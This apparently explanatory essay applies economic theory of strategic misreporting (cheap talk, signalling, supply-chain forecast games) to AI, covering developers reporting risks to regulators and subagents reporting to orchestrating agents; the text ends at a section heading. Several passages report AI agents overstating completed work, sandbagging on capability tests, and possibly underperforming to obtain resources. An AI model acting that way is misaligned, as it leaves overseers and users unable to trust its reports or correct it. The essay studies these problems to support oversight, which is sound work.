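# Getting truthful reports on AI capabilities, incidents and risks from those who gain by distorting them

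## Who reports, who acts on the report, and what each side gains

Strategic misreporting arises when one party knows something that a second party has to act on, and the first gains if the second is mistaken about it. Economists call such knowledge *private information*. The party that holds it and makes a statement about it is the *reporter*, and the party that acts on the statement is the *receiver*. Economists have studied such pairs since the 1960s. From about 2000, researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stocks and deliveries, analyzed the problem in detail for supply chains. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI). A company that builds an AI model knows more about the model's dangers than the government body that oversees the company, and an AI program that does one part of a job has more information about its own work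 than the program that assigned it.

### The supplier's problem

Suppose a manufacturer buys a critical component from a single supplier. Well before it places a firm order, the manufacturer sends a forecast of how many units it will need. Capacity takes time to build, so the supplier has to spend money based on that forecast. Spare capacity lets the manufacturer meet high demand, but if demand turns out low, the manufacturer orders less and the supplier bears the cost of the idle machines.

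The manufacturer therefore gains by forecasting high. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Lariviere and Cachon, 2001) describes this conflict and how the supplier, aware of the bias, may not trust even an honest forecast. A manufacturer whose demand really is strong then gets too little capacity, and both firms lose sales.

In 2001 Cisco, the networking equipment maker, took a net charge of about $2.1 billion for excess inventory after expected demand failed to appear. Through most of 2000 its customers wanted more than it could ship. Customers and resellers who were tired of waiting began to order from several distributors at once, according to MHL News, a logistics trade publication. Cisco stockpiled components, added workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Then the customers cancelled the duplicate orders, and new orders did not come. In April 2001 Cisco expected an excess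 inventory charge of about $2.5 billion (Cisco 2001). Its annual report shows a final charge of $2,249 million, less a later benefit of $187 million.

Double ordering accounts for some unknown share of Cisco's loss. Cisco's own explanation is that demand fell suddenly after it had built up stocks and committed in advance to buy scarce components, and telecoms spending was falling across the industry that year. The customers who double ordered each wanted a better place in the queue and did not set out to trick Cisco into overbuilding. But they could cancel their orders more easily than Cisco could get out of the purchase commitments it had signed with its own suppliers. By the end of July 2001, Cisco had used $329 million of its inventory reserve to settle those commitments.

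### The same problem in AI

A *developer* here is a company that builds AI models, and a *regulator* is a government body that can restrict what the company does with them. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that divides a task among *subagents*, each of which carries out one part and reports back. The developer appears twice in the table because it has two audiences that want to hear different things.

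| Reporter and receiver | What only the reporter knows | What the receiver decides | Which way the reporter leans | Who bears the cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to supplier | Expected demand | How much capacity to build | Demand too high | The supplier |
| Developer to regulator | Internal test results, safety problems, incidents | Whether to permit, restrict or investigate | Danger too low | Mostly the public |
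| Developer to investor | What its models can really do | How much money to put in | Capability too high | The investor |
| Subagent to orchestrator | What it read, ran and skipped | Whether to accept, check or redo the work, and what resources to grant | Success too high, or need for resources too high | The user who relies on the result |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what data their models were trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the models performed on internal evaluations, while outsiders often do not. The gap is wider for models that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

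The claim that developers tend to understate danger is an inference from their incentives. It assumes that the regulator would act on bad news, and that the developer fears delay more than the harm itself or getting caught. Some developers might gain by exaggerating danger, if alarming claims impress investors or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more. A public statement reaches regulators and investors together, which limits how far a developer can distort it in either direction, although describing a system as "extremely capable and perfectly safe" would appeal to both.

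Unlike the manufacturer in the forecasting story, developers can also choose not to find out how risky their models are. A company that never ran a test can truthfully report that it has no evidence of danger. Mulani and Whittlestone warn in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that a reporting scheme must not discourage laboratories from running evaluations that might reveal risks.

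With subagents, the information gap comes from how people build these systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) traces it to three sources. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, so much of what a subagent sees never reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator also cannot work out a subagent's reasons by inspecting its billions of numerical parameters. And it often gets either no account of the subagent's reasoning or only a summary written afterwards.

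Two studies suggest that AI agents' reports tend to overstate what the agents have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final response with the log of what the model had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs the response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. That share is partly due to how the claims were collected, since users are probably less likely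 to complain when a program works better than promised than when it crashes.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, avoids this bias because it checked admissions of failure as well as claims of success. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but every error overstated what the agent had completed. Most of this evidence concerns final reports to a person, so applying it to subagents assumes that they report to a program much as they would to a user.

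A subagent can gain from a false report without wishing to deceive anyone. The gain can be no more than credit from an automated evaluator that accepts claims of success without checking the records. Yang and colleagues point out that training on such feedback may reinforce the habit of making false claims. Rauba and colleagues argue that agents can also acquire goals of their own, which would make them closely comparable to self-interested employees. They also raise the possibility that an agent underperforms on purpose to get access to resources. The case that agents inflate requests for time or computing power still rests mainly on such reasoning about incentives.

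### Capabilities, incidents and risk estimates

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to governments, each other and outside experts. It has separate entries for dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and risk assessments. Receivers need a different way to catch false reports of each kind.

A capability report concerns what a model can do now, such as finding a security hole in a piece of software. A receiver with access to the model can test some of this, but tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". A model that can break into a system can also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, while a model without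 the skill cannot produce the break-in. A demonstration can therefore settle a claim of strength made to an investor, but a failed test cannot settle a claim of weakness made to a regulator, because a weak model and a sandbagging one fail in the same way. Even claims of strength need a well-chosen test, because a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the answers, without giving it the skill being tested.

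An incident report describes something that has already happened. Kolt and colleagues include deaths, damage to infrastructure and security breaches, and also "near misses", where the harm did not materialise. The company probably has a record of what happened, and the difficulty is that it may not report it. Whatever the law requires the company to report, a regulator that has never heard of an incident does not know to ask about it, and a near miss leaves no victim to complain. A subagent's statement that it ran the tests is also a claim about the past, but an orchestrator with access to the execution log can check it.

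A risk estimate is a probability, and a single outcome cannot prove it wrong unless the estimate was zero or one. Developers publish such judgements, sometimes in words instead of numbers, in *risk reports*, which assess the harm their models could cause and the safeguards against it. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% a year when the true figure is 10%. In nine years out of ten there is no accident, and the developer looks honest. A developer whose true risk is 1% cannot quickly show it either. A year without an accident has a probability of 0.99 if the risk is 1% and 0.90 if it is 10%, so each such year favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. It takes 32 years without an accident to favour it by twenty to one (1.1 to the power of 32 is about 21), and the model will be out of use by then. An accident in the first year would favour the higher figure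 by ten to one, but it would not refute the lower one, since events with a probability of 1% do occur.

### The basic concepts

A report is *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The manufacturer's forecast is cheap talk, and so is a subagent's assurance that all went well when the orchestrator cannot see the log. How much cheap talk conveys depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two opposite assumptions common among economists, that communication generally leads to efficient results and that cheap talk is never credible.

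Economists predict what people will report by looking for an *equilibrium*, in which each party does the best it can for itself given what the others are doing. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and values at *x*, and that Peter values at *y*. Each names a price without seeing the other's, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade whenever *y* exceeds *x*, as they should. But Erika does better by asking slightly more than *x*. She loses only the sales in which Peter's bid was barely above *x*, which were worth almost nothing to her, and gets a better price in all the others. Peter bids slightly less than *y* for the same reason.

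If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party's bid is a linear function of its value, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when *y* exceeds *x* by at least 1/4. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades never take place. These are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose about 16% of the total possible gain. Neither party is acting maliciously, and both would be better off on average if both could be made to tell the truth.

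Rules are *incentive-compatible* if they make telling the truth the reporter's best choice, which the rules of the piano sale do not. A reporter's *type* is what it privately knows, such as whether a manufacturer faces high or low demand, or whether a developer's model is risky or safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies these ideas to AI companies that know more than their regulator. It assumes that each company maximises its expected utility. As the paper notes, real companies may be averse to risk, reason badly or coordinate with one another. Its guarantees would then be weaker.

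When talk alone is not enough, either side can try a more expensive method. *Information Sharing and Supply Chain Coordination* (Chen, 2001) uses the standard names, *signalling* and *screening*. In signalling, the informed party makes its claim credible by backing it with money. The seller of a sound used car can offer a warranty at little cost, but the same warranty would cost the seller of a bad car far more. In screening, the uninformed party moves first and offers a menu. A supplier might offer a low unit price to a buyer who pays a large deposit and a higher price to a buyer who pays none, expecting that only a manufacturer with strong demand will choose the deposit. If different types make different choices, so that the receiver learns the truth, the result is a *separating equilibrium*.

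Both ideas could plausibly apply to AI. A developer could signal that its model is safe by accepting unlimited liability for damage the model causes. A regulator could screen developers by offering a choice between quick approval with heavy liability and slow approval with outside testing. Either would work only if the developer knows how risky its model is and can pay for the damage.

The *revelation principle* narrows the range of rules to consider. If a set of rules can produce an outcome in equilibrium, so can rules that simply ask the reporter for its private information and make an honest answer its best choice. The theorem assumes that the receiver can commit in advance to how it will use the answer.

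*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) explains why that assumption matters: an honest answer reveals the reporter's type to the receiver, and a reporter who expects the receiver to exploit that knowledge later has a reason to misreport now. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that a receiver with limited ability to commit may still do best with rules that make honesty an optimal strategy for the reporter. But the reporter may not always follow that strategy, so some misreporting can remain even under the best available rules.

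Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the principle for AI agents, and it too requires the designer to commit in advance to how it will respond to reports. An orchestrator may be able to do this, since an engineer can code its response to each kind of report beforehand, but this helps only if the subagent's behaviour responds to the rule. Commitment is harder for a regulator, because a developer that discloses a near miss in return for lenient treatment has to believe that the promise will hold after a scandal or a change of government. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest specific assurances about how the government may use what laboratories report, and perhaps protection from liability, which would give the developer more than goodwill to rely on.

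## When a costless report tells the receiver nothing

A promise of protection removes one reason to misreport, but often the receiver still has only the report to go on. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) analyzes a simple case in which a manufacturer sends a forecast to a supplier once, under a contract that fixes only the price per unit, and the supplier cannot check the forecast. In theory, the forecast then has no effect on what the supplier builds, even when it is true.

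### The forecast game

Demand in the game has three parts:

demand = average + private forecast + noise

Both firms know the average, which is 250 units. Only the manufacturer knows the private forecast, which is equally likely to be any value from −150 to +150. Neither firm knows the noise, which is equally likely to be any value from −25 to +25. If the private forecast is +100, the manufacturer knows that demand will be between 325 and 375, while the supplier knows only that it will be between 75 and 425.

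The manufacturer sends its report, and the supplier then builds capacity at a cost of 60 per unit. Once demand is known, the manufacturer buys what it can sell, up to the supplier's capacity, at a wholesale price of 75, and resells it at 100. The supplier earns 15 on each unit it sells and loses 60 on each unit of capacity that stands idle. The manufacturer earns 25 on every unit sold and pays nothing for idle capacity.

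The supplier's choice is known as the *newsvendor problem*, after the newspaper seller who has to buy papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. The 200th unit of capacity costs 60 whether or not it is used and brings in 75 only if demand reaches 200, so it is worth building if the chance of that is above 60/75, or 0.8. Each further unit is less likely to be needed, so the supplier should add capacity until the chance that demand exceeds it drops to 0.8 and the chance that demand falls short is 0.2. Operations researchers call this 0.2 the *critical fractile*. It equals the profit lost on a missing unit (15) divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on an idle unit (15 + 60).

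If the supplier knew that the private forecast was +100, it would build 325 + 0.2 × 50 = 335 units. For any other known forecast, it would build 235 plus the forecast. A supplier that ignores reports has to allow for every possible forecast. The average plus the private forecast is spread evenly from 100 to 400, and the noise blurs the two ends of that range without moving the 20% point, so this supplier builds 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 160 units.

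The expected profits follow from the same figures:

| True private forecast and supplier's belief | Capacity | Supplier's profit | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100, supplier knows it | 335 | 4,950 | 8,350 |
| +100, supplier ignores reports | 160 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| −100, supplier knows it | 135 | 1,950 | 3,350 |
| −100, supplier ignores reports | 160 | 1,481 | 3,694 |
| −100, supplier believes a report of +100 | 335 | −8,850 | 3,750 |

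A manufacturer with weak demand gains only 400 if the supplier believes its false report, while the supplier loses 10,800. The manufacturer bears none of that loss, so it has no reason to report truthfully. But both firms also lose if the supplier ignores reports. Averaged over all possible forecasts, the supplier then earns 1,924, compared with 3,450 if it always knew the truth, and the manufacturer earns 3,841 instead of 5,850. Together they lose 38% of what they could have earned.

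### Why no report changes the capacity

Suppose the report did make a difference, and the supplier built 150 units when a manufacturer reported "weak" and 250 when it reported "strong".

Extra capacity never hurts the manufacturer, and it helps whenever demand might exceed the smaller amount. So a manufacturer does better to send "strong" unless it is certain that demand will not exceed 150.

The supplier can work this out, so on hearing "weak" it concludes that demand will be 150 at most. But under the newsvendor rule, it should stop building at the capacity that demand still has an 80% chance of exceeding. After "weak", demand has no chance of exceeding 150, so building 150 was a mistake and the supplier would build less. The same contradiction appears for any other two different capacities. So in equilibrium, every report that manufacturers actually send must lead to the same capacity.

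That capacity has to be 160. After each report, the supplier builds the capacity that demand has a 20% chance of falling below. If it builds the same capacity after every report, demand also has a 20% chance of falling below that capacity overall, which is true only of 160. The supplier would have built the same amount without any report.

The result depends on the manufacturer paying nothing for idle capacity and having no scruples about lying. When Özer and colleagues had people play the game in a laboratory, the players cooperated more than the result predicts, which the researchers attributed to trust.

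The argument applies directly to a developer that always prefers a lighter response from its regulator, however dangerous its model is. If one report brought lighter restrictions than another, every developer would send it, and the regulator would learn nothing from it. This assumes that the regulator cannot check the report and that the developer bears none of the harm. A subagent that gets the same credit for all accepted work, good or bad, is in the same position when it reports that it has finished. Manufacturing has a rough equivalent of the risk report. Suppliers often assess their own *yield*, the share of their output that is usable, and pass the result to buyers without being bound by it. Lu (2024), in *Can a Supplier's Yield Risk Be Truthfully Communicated via Cheap Talk?*, treats these self-assessments as cheap talk.

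### When interests partly agree

The manufacturer in the forecast game would never think the supplier had built too much, but many reporters do have a limit to what they want. A doctor may want a patient to exercise somewhat more than the patient would choose, but not to the point of collapse. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a vague report can still be informative in such cases. In equilibrium, the reporter reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

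In the standard example, the truth is a number *s*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action *a*, and its loss is (*a* − *s*)², so with full knowledge it would choose *a* = *s*. The reporter's loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², so it would prefer *a* = *s* + *b*. The receiver knows *b*, the reporter's *bias*.

Exact reports cannot last when the reporter is biased. Suppose the reporter wants the receiver's action to be 0.05 higher than the truth warrants. If the receiver took reports at face value, the reporter would add 0.05 to the truth. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, and the reporter would respond by adding more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Comparative Cheap Talk*, use this escalation to explain why precise communication breaks down. Broad categories stop it, because overstating by a whole category can push the action higher than even the reporter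 wants.

The cut-offs between categories follow from one condition, that a reporter whose *s* is exactly at a cut-off *t* must be indifferent between reporting the category below and the category above. Otherwise, reporters just to one side of *t* would switch categories. A receiver who knows only that *s* is in a certain range does best to choose the midpoint of that range, so the reporter's preferred action, *t* + *b*, must be halfway between the midpoints of the two categories.

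If the lower category has length *p* and the upper one length *q*, the midpoints are *t* − *p*/2 and *t* + *q*/2. Halfway between them is *t* + (*q* − *p*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives

*q* − *p* = 4*b*

Each category is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, *b*. With a bias of 0.05 the difference is 0.2, so three categories have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so *x* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth category would not fit, because the lengths added to *x* would total 1.2. Two categories fit only if 4*b* is less than 1, so a reporter with a bias of 0.25 or more can convey nothing.

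A bias of 0.05 allows at most three categories, but the parties may end up with fewer. According to the theorem, as stated in lecture slides from Columbia University, there is an equilibrium for every number of categories from one up to the maximum. With only one category, the receiver ignores the report. The theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and published a corrected one.

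### A developer that wants a milder response

To apply the model to AI, let *s* be how dangerous a model is and *a* how severely the regulator responds, from 0 for no restriction to 1 for a ban. The developer wants a response of *s* − 0.05, slightly milder than the regulator would choose. The longest category is now at the safe end, and the cut-offs move to 0.533 and 0.867. The regulator responds to "low danger" with 0.267, to "medium" with 0.7 and to "high" with 0.933.

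A developer whose model has a danger of 0.6 would like a response of 0.55. Reporting "medium" would get a response of 0.7, which is 0.15 more severe than the developer wants, and reporting "low" would get 0.267, which is 0.283 milder. So the developer truthfully reports "medium".

A report of high danger from this developer is quite precise, since it narrows the truth to a range of 0.133. A report of low danger covers more than half the scale. The larger the bias, the more lopsided this becomes:

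| Developer's bias | Most categories possible | Cut-offs on the danger scale | Cut in regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263, 0.486, 0.669, 0.811, 0.914, 0.977 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533, 0.867 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.700 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.900 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The developer also loses from this vagueness. With a bias of 0.05 and three categories, its expected loss is 0.0184. If it could bind itself to report the exact truth, its loss would be 0.0025, which comes only from its disagreement with the regulator. It would accept such an arrangement before it knew how dangerous its model was, but a developer that had since learned its model was fairly dangerous might prefer to stay vague.

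This helps a real regulator only if the developer sometimes thinks a response is too mild. A company that expects a disaster to ruin it, or to bring much harsher rules on the whole industry, may want the regulator to step in when an AI model is dangerous enough. If a company always wants the lightest response, the situation is the same as in the forecast game, and no report is informative. The theoretical model also assumes that the regulator knows the size of the company's bias and can choose any response on the scale. Real regulators have to guess the bias, which probably differs between companies.

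### Reports that affect two decisions

Supply-chain researchers have looked for conditions that make a buyer's forecast credible even when no payment or purchase depends on it. The forecast may be credible if it also affects a second decision, in which the buyer would rather look weak.

Chu, Shamir and Shin (2017), in *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain*, study a supplier that sets both the wholesale price and the capacity. The supplier builds more if the buyer forecasts high demand but charges less if the forecast is low, so the buyer has reasons both to overstate and to understate demand. These can balance when sharing the forecast is valuable enough, and the buyer then tells the truth. This works only if the buyer reports before the supplier has set both price and capacity. Greater uncertainty about demand can make the forecast more credible and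 leave both firms better off. For more general patterns of demand, the firms share forecasts as ranges, as Crawford and Sobel's reporters do.

The forecast game gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that the private forecast can only be −100 or +100. At a fixed price of 75, a manufacturer with weak demand gained 400 by claiming +100. Now let the supplier charge 78 to anyone who reports strong demand. The false claim earns 22 × 150 = 3,300, while the truth earns 3,350, so the lie no longer pays. A manufacturer with strong demand still reports it, because claiming weak demand to save 3 per unit would cost it about 200 units of capacity. (In Chu, Shamir and Shin's model the supplier chooses the price in its own interest, so nobody can simply set it at a convenient level.)

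An AI counterpart would need a claim that brings both a benefit and a burden to whoever makes it. A government agency that buys AI systems and also sets safety conditions for them might pay more for a model with strong hacking skills and impose stricter conditions on it. A developer that exaggerated those skills would then get both a better price and stricter conditions. This would keep the report honest only if the agency had not already decided the price or the conditions, and if the two effects mattered about equally to the developer. The developer must also be unable to make different claims to different offices, such as telling the purchasing office that the model is powerful and the safety office that it is harmless. The same approach might suit an orchestrator that asks a subagent how difficult a task is. A subagent that exaggerates the difficulty might get more computing time, but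 it might also lose the task to a stronger agent. That would deter exaggeration only if training had led the subagent to favour keeping tasks.

### Reporting how accurate a forecast is

A buyer usually knows both its demand forecast and how reliable that forecast is. Lu and Tomlin (2025), in *Credible Cheap-Talk Communication of Private Demand Information on Both the Forecast Average*, show that a buyer who reports both can communicate credibly and informatively under very general conditions. If the supplier has several sources of capacity with different costs, the report can also change what the supplier does and raise the supplier's profit.

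To see why the second source matters, suppose the supplier can build firm capacity at 60 per unit, as before, or reserve a subcontractor's capacity at 3 per unit and pay another 60 for each unit it uses. It earns 15, before the reservation fee, on each subcontracted unit that sells, so it keeps reserving until the chance of needing the next unit drops to 3/15, or 20%. Firm capacity is cheaper only for units with more than a 95% chance of selling.

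Suppose one buyer knows that its demand will be between 140 and 240, and another knows that its demand will be between 60 and 260. All values in each range are equally likely. The supplier wants a total capacity of 220 for each buyer, but it should make 145 of those units firm for the buyer with the more accurate forecast and only 70 for the other. The buyers care only about the total, so neither gains by imitating the other, and the supplier can rely on what they say. If the supplier had only one source of capacity, the report could still be true, but the supplier would have no use for it.

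The numbers in this example were chosen so that the two totals match. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, explain why such matches are easy to find when a reporter knows about two things. They describe a news network that wants its audience to think two political scandals are as serious as possible, and that gains four times as much from exaggerating the first as the second. If the two sides of a square measure the seriousness of the two scandals, the truth is a point in the square. A line through the centre divides the square in two, and the network can say only which side of the line the truth is on. If the network prefers one message at some angle of the line, it prefers the other after the line makes half a turn. At some angle in between it is indifferent, so it has no reason to lie.

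This works even for a network with a very strong bias, as long as the audience knows its preferences and those preferences do not depend on the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that if the reporter's gain is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates, a reporter who knows about *N* things can reveal almost everything on *N* − 1 dimensions. The overall level, which the reporter always wants to push in the same direction, stays hidden.

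This implies that an AI developer's comparisons may be credible when its general reassurances are not. The developer might truthfully tell a regulator that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology, or that it has much weaker evidence for its estimate of one risk than for its estimate of another. The regulator would need at least two possible responses that suit different facts and that the developer dislikes equally, such as longer testing before release and closer monitoring afterwards. The regulator would then learn which response fits better, but not whether the model is safe enough to release.

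Lu and Tomlin also find that a supplier can lose by expanding its capacity or making it cheaper, because the buyer may then reveal less. A regulator that gained a new power could in principle have the same problem, if that power gave developers a reason to favour one answer over another.

### When the reporter owns part of the receiver

In the forecast game, a lie that earned the manufacturer 400 cost the supplier 10,800. If the manufacturer had owned even a small part of the supplier, it would have borne some of that loss. *Partial Vertical Ownership, Capacity Investment and Information Exchange in a Supply Chain* (Avinadav and Shamir, 2022) studies a buyer that holds shares in its supplier but does not control it. Such holdings are common, and the paper gives the example of Toyota, which owned 25% of the parts maker Denso.

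Their model has two possible levels of demand. A buyer with strong demand always says so, since understating it would hurt both firms. A buyer with weak demand tells the truth if its share in the supplier is at least

the buyer's own gain from the lie ÷ the supplier's loss from the lie

In the forecast game with private forecasts of −100 and +100, the buyer would need a share in the supplier of 400/10,800, or about 3.7%, to remove the gain from lying. In one of Avinadav and Shamir's examples, average demand is either 110 or 120, capacity costs 11, the wholesale price is 20 and the retail price is 30. The false report earns the buyer 30 and costs the supplier 50, so the buyer would need a 60% share. If the retail price rises to 40, the buyer gains 60 and no share is large enough, because the lie now raises the two firms' combined profit and part-ownership can prevent only lies that lower it.

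The required share is much smaller when the two demand levels are far apart. Avinadav and Shamir find that, in general, a bigger gap in knowledge between the firms makes honest communication easier. A large exaggeration leaves the supplier with a lot of idle capacity, whereas a small one costs it very little.

That is also a weakness once the forecast can take any value in a range. A supplier that builds slightly more than its best amount loses almost nothing, so a part-owner still gains by slightly inflating its forecast. In the original forecast game, with forecasts anywhere from −150 to +150, a manufacturer with a 20% share would want about 25 units more than the supplier would choose to build. Because there would be a limit to how much the manufacturer wanted, a vague report could still be credible, but only barely. In one such equilibrium, the manufacturer reveals only whether its private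 forecast is below about −132. The 3.7% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only two forecasts are possible.

A regulator has no shares to sell, and the losses from a false safety report fall mostly on the public. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to bear a fixed fraction of the harm its models cause. By analogy with the forecast game, this should deter a developer more reliably from calling a very dangerous model safe than from slightly understating the danger in a borderline case. The developer would also have to be able to pay.

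With subagents, an engineer may be able to set the share directly, by making part of a subagent's training reward depend on the quality of the finished job. Suppose that a false claim of success earns the subagent 1 point and lowers the score of the finished job by 5. A 20% share would cancel the gain. If the evaluator notices the damage only half the time, the share must be 40%. This assumes that training on such a reward changes what the subagent reports.

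## How far trust and a track record can replace a contract

A buyer who bears part of the supplier's losses has a financial reason to report truthfully. But many firms exchange forecasts under contracts that fix only a price, and suppliers still give those forecasts some weight. Some people dislike lying, and their partners may count on that. A firm that expects to deal with the same partner again also risks its credibility if it lies.

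### What people did in the forecast game

In theory, the manufacturer's reports in the forecast game are worthless. Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this by paying people to play the game. They combined a low or high cost of capacity with small or large noise in demand (±25 or ±75 units), and eight participants played each of the four combinations for 100 rounds. The software paired participants randomly and anonymously in every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

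| Capacity cost | Noise in demand | Slope of report on true forecast | Joint profit predicted by theory | Joint profit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ±25 | 0.94 | 89% | 96% |
| High | ±25 | 0.96 | 65% | 93% |
| Low | ±75 | 0.96 | 90% | 93% |
| High | ±75 | 0.65 | 67% | 78% |

A slope of 0.96 means that when the true forecast was 100 units higher, the report was on average 96 units higher. In theory the slope should be zero. A high slope shows that reports were informative, but not that they were honest. A manufacturer who added 50 units to every forecast would have a slope of 1, and a supplier who knew this could subtract the 50.

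The profit columns give the two firms' joint profit as a percentage of what a single owner of both would earn if that owner knew the forecast. When capacity was expensive, trust closed 80% of the gap between the theoretical prediction and the best possible result if noise was small, but only a third if noise was large. In the second case, a supplier risks a lot by believing a report, and low demand afterwards is weak evidence of a lie because it could easily be bad luck.

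Eight people per treatment is a small sample, even if they produced 400 reports. In *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (2023), Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated the treatment with expensive capacity and large noise, where the original effect was smallest. They had 44 participants at Michigan and 46 at Cornell, and cut the game to 30 rounds because the pandemic made it hard to fill three-hour sessions. The slopes were 0.75 at Michigan and 0.72 at Cornell, slightly higher than the original 0.65.

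The Cornell results also show how far production was from ideal when suppliers only partly trusted reports. On average, a manufacturer who expected demand of 100 reported about 180, and one who expected 400 reported about 395. Suppliers who received those reports built about 156 and 287 units. If they had known the true forecasts, their best choices would have been 55 and 355. They built far too much when expected demand was low and too little when it was high, although they still distinguished the two better than a supplier who ignored reports.

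### A model of partial trust

Özer, Zheng and Chen explain these results by adding two quantities to the theory. One is the supplier's trust, a number from 0 to 1. The other is the manufacturer's discomfort at lying, which grows with the size of the exaggeration and is subtracted from profit.

Suppose the manufacturer reports a private forecast of +100 in the version with small noise and expensive capacity, and the supplier's trust is 0.5. The supplier gives half the weight to the report and half to its own guess, which can range from −150 to +100. It rules out anything higher because a manufacturer has no reason to understate demand. It therefore believes the private forecast is between −25 and +100, and under the newsvendor rule it builds 250 units. It would build 335 with full trust and 150 with none.

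Suppose the manufacturer's true forecast is +100 and it considers reporting +150. The half-trusting supplier would build 280 units instead of 250. The manufacturer would sell all 30 extra units and earn another 750, or 15 for each unit of exaggeration. If its discomfort at exaggerating is worth more than 15 per unit of exaggeration, it tells the truth.

People differ in both respects, so the model allows for anything from complete honesty to worthless talk. It also implies that higher stakes should make people less honest, unless the discomfort of lying grows as fast as the profit. For example, a student who gives up a few dollars to avoid lying might still lie for a million.

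Özer, Zheng and Chen also had people play repeatedly with the same partner. Trust rose, even when suppliers never learned the manufacturer's private forecast. The supplier could still compare each report with the demand that followed, and the manufacturer knew it would face the same supplier in the next round.

### Students in two countries, and executives

How much repetition helps seems to depend on who is playing. For *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (2014), Özer, Zheng and Ren ran the game with students at the University of Texas at Dallas and Tsinghua University in Beijing, both within each country and between the two. Groups of 20 to 24 played 15 rounds, with partners changing every round in some groups and staying the same in others. The table gives the results with expensive capacity.

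| Supplier and retailer | Average exaggeration, changing partners | Average exaggeration, same partner | Change in joint profit with the same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and US | 21 units | 7 units | −3 points (not significant) |
| US and Chinese | 42 units | 24 units | +6 points |
| Chinese and US | 27 units | 11 units | +10 points |
| Chinese and Chinese | 48 units | 22 units | +12 points |

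When partners changed and both players came from the same country, Chinese retailers exaggerated about twice as much as American ones. With a fixed partner, the differences in exaggeration between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Staying together did not measurably raise the joint profit of all-American pairs, perhaps because they started with more trust. The players were students from one university in each country, so the results are weak evidence about Chinese and American companies in general.

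The study also separated distrust from mistakes in choosing a quantity. In the newsvendor problem, where people must choose a quantity before they know demand, they tend to choose one too close to average demand. So every participant first played 15 rounds against a computer that always reported the true forecast. Özer, Zheng and Ren then measured how much further each supplier cut its production when the report came from a person. With changing partners and expensive capacity, American suppliers cut another 21 units for American retailers, and Chinese suppliers cut another 56 for Chinese retailers. But Chinese suppliers cut only another 36 for American retailers, whom they had never met. In a survey afterwards, the Chinese participants rated Americans as more trustworthy than Chinese people, and the Americans were more honest in this game.

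Managers might behave differently from students, since their jobs reward them for making money. Choi, Özer and Zheng (2018), in *Network Trust and Trust Behaviors Among Executives in Supply Chain Interactions*, ran the forecast game with executives, many of them in top management at large companies, who had 17 years of work experience on average. Trust still affected the outcome. The researchers estimate that greater trust and honesty could raise expected profit by up to 41% for the supplier, but only 6% for the retailer and 5% for the two together. The executives also relied on their general beliefs about the network of people they did business with, especially if they had varied careers. Those who had previously benefited from trusting others relied on these beliefs less. But this was an experiment, so no one could lose a job or a major customer by lying.

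### Judging a reporter by its record

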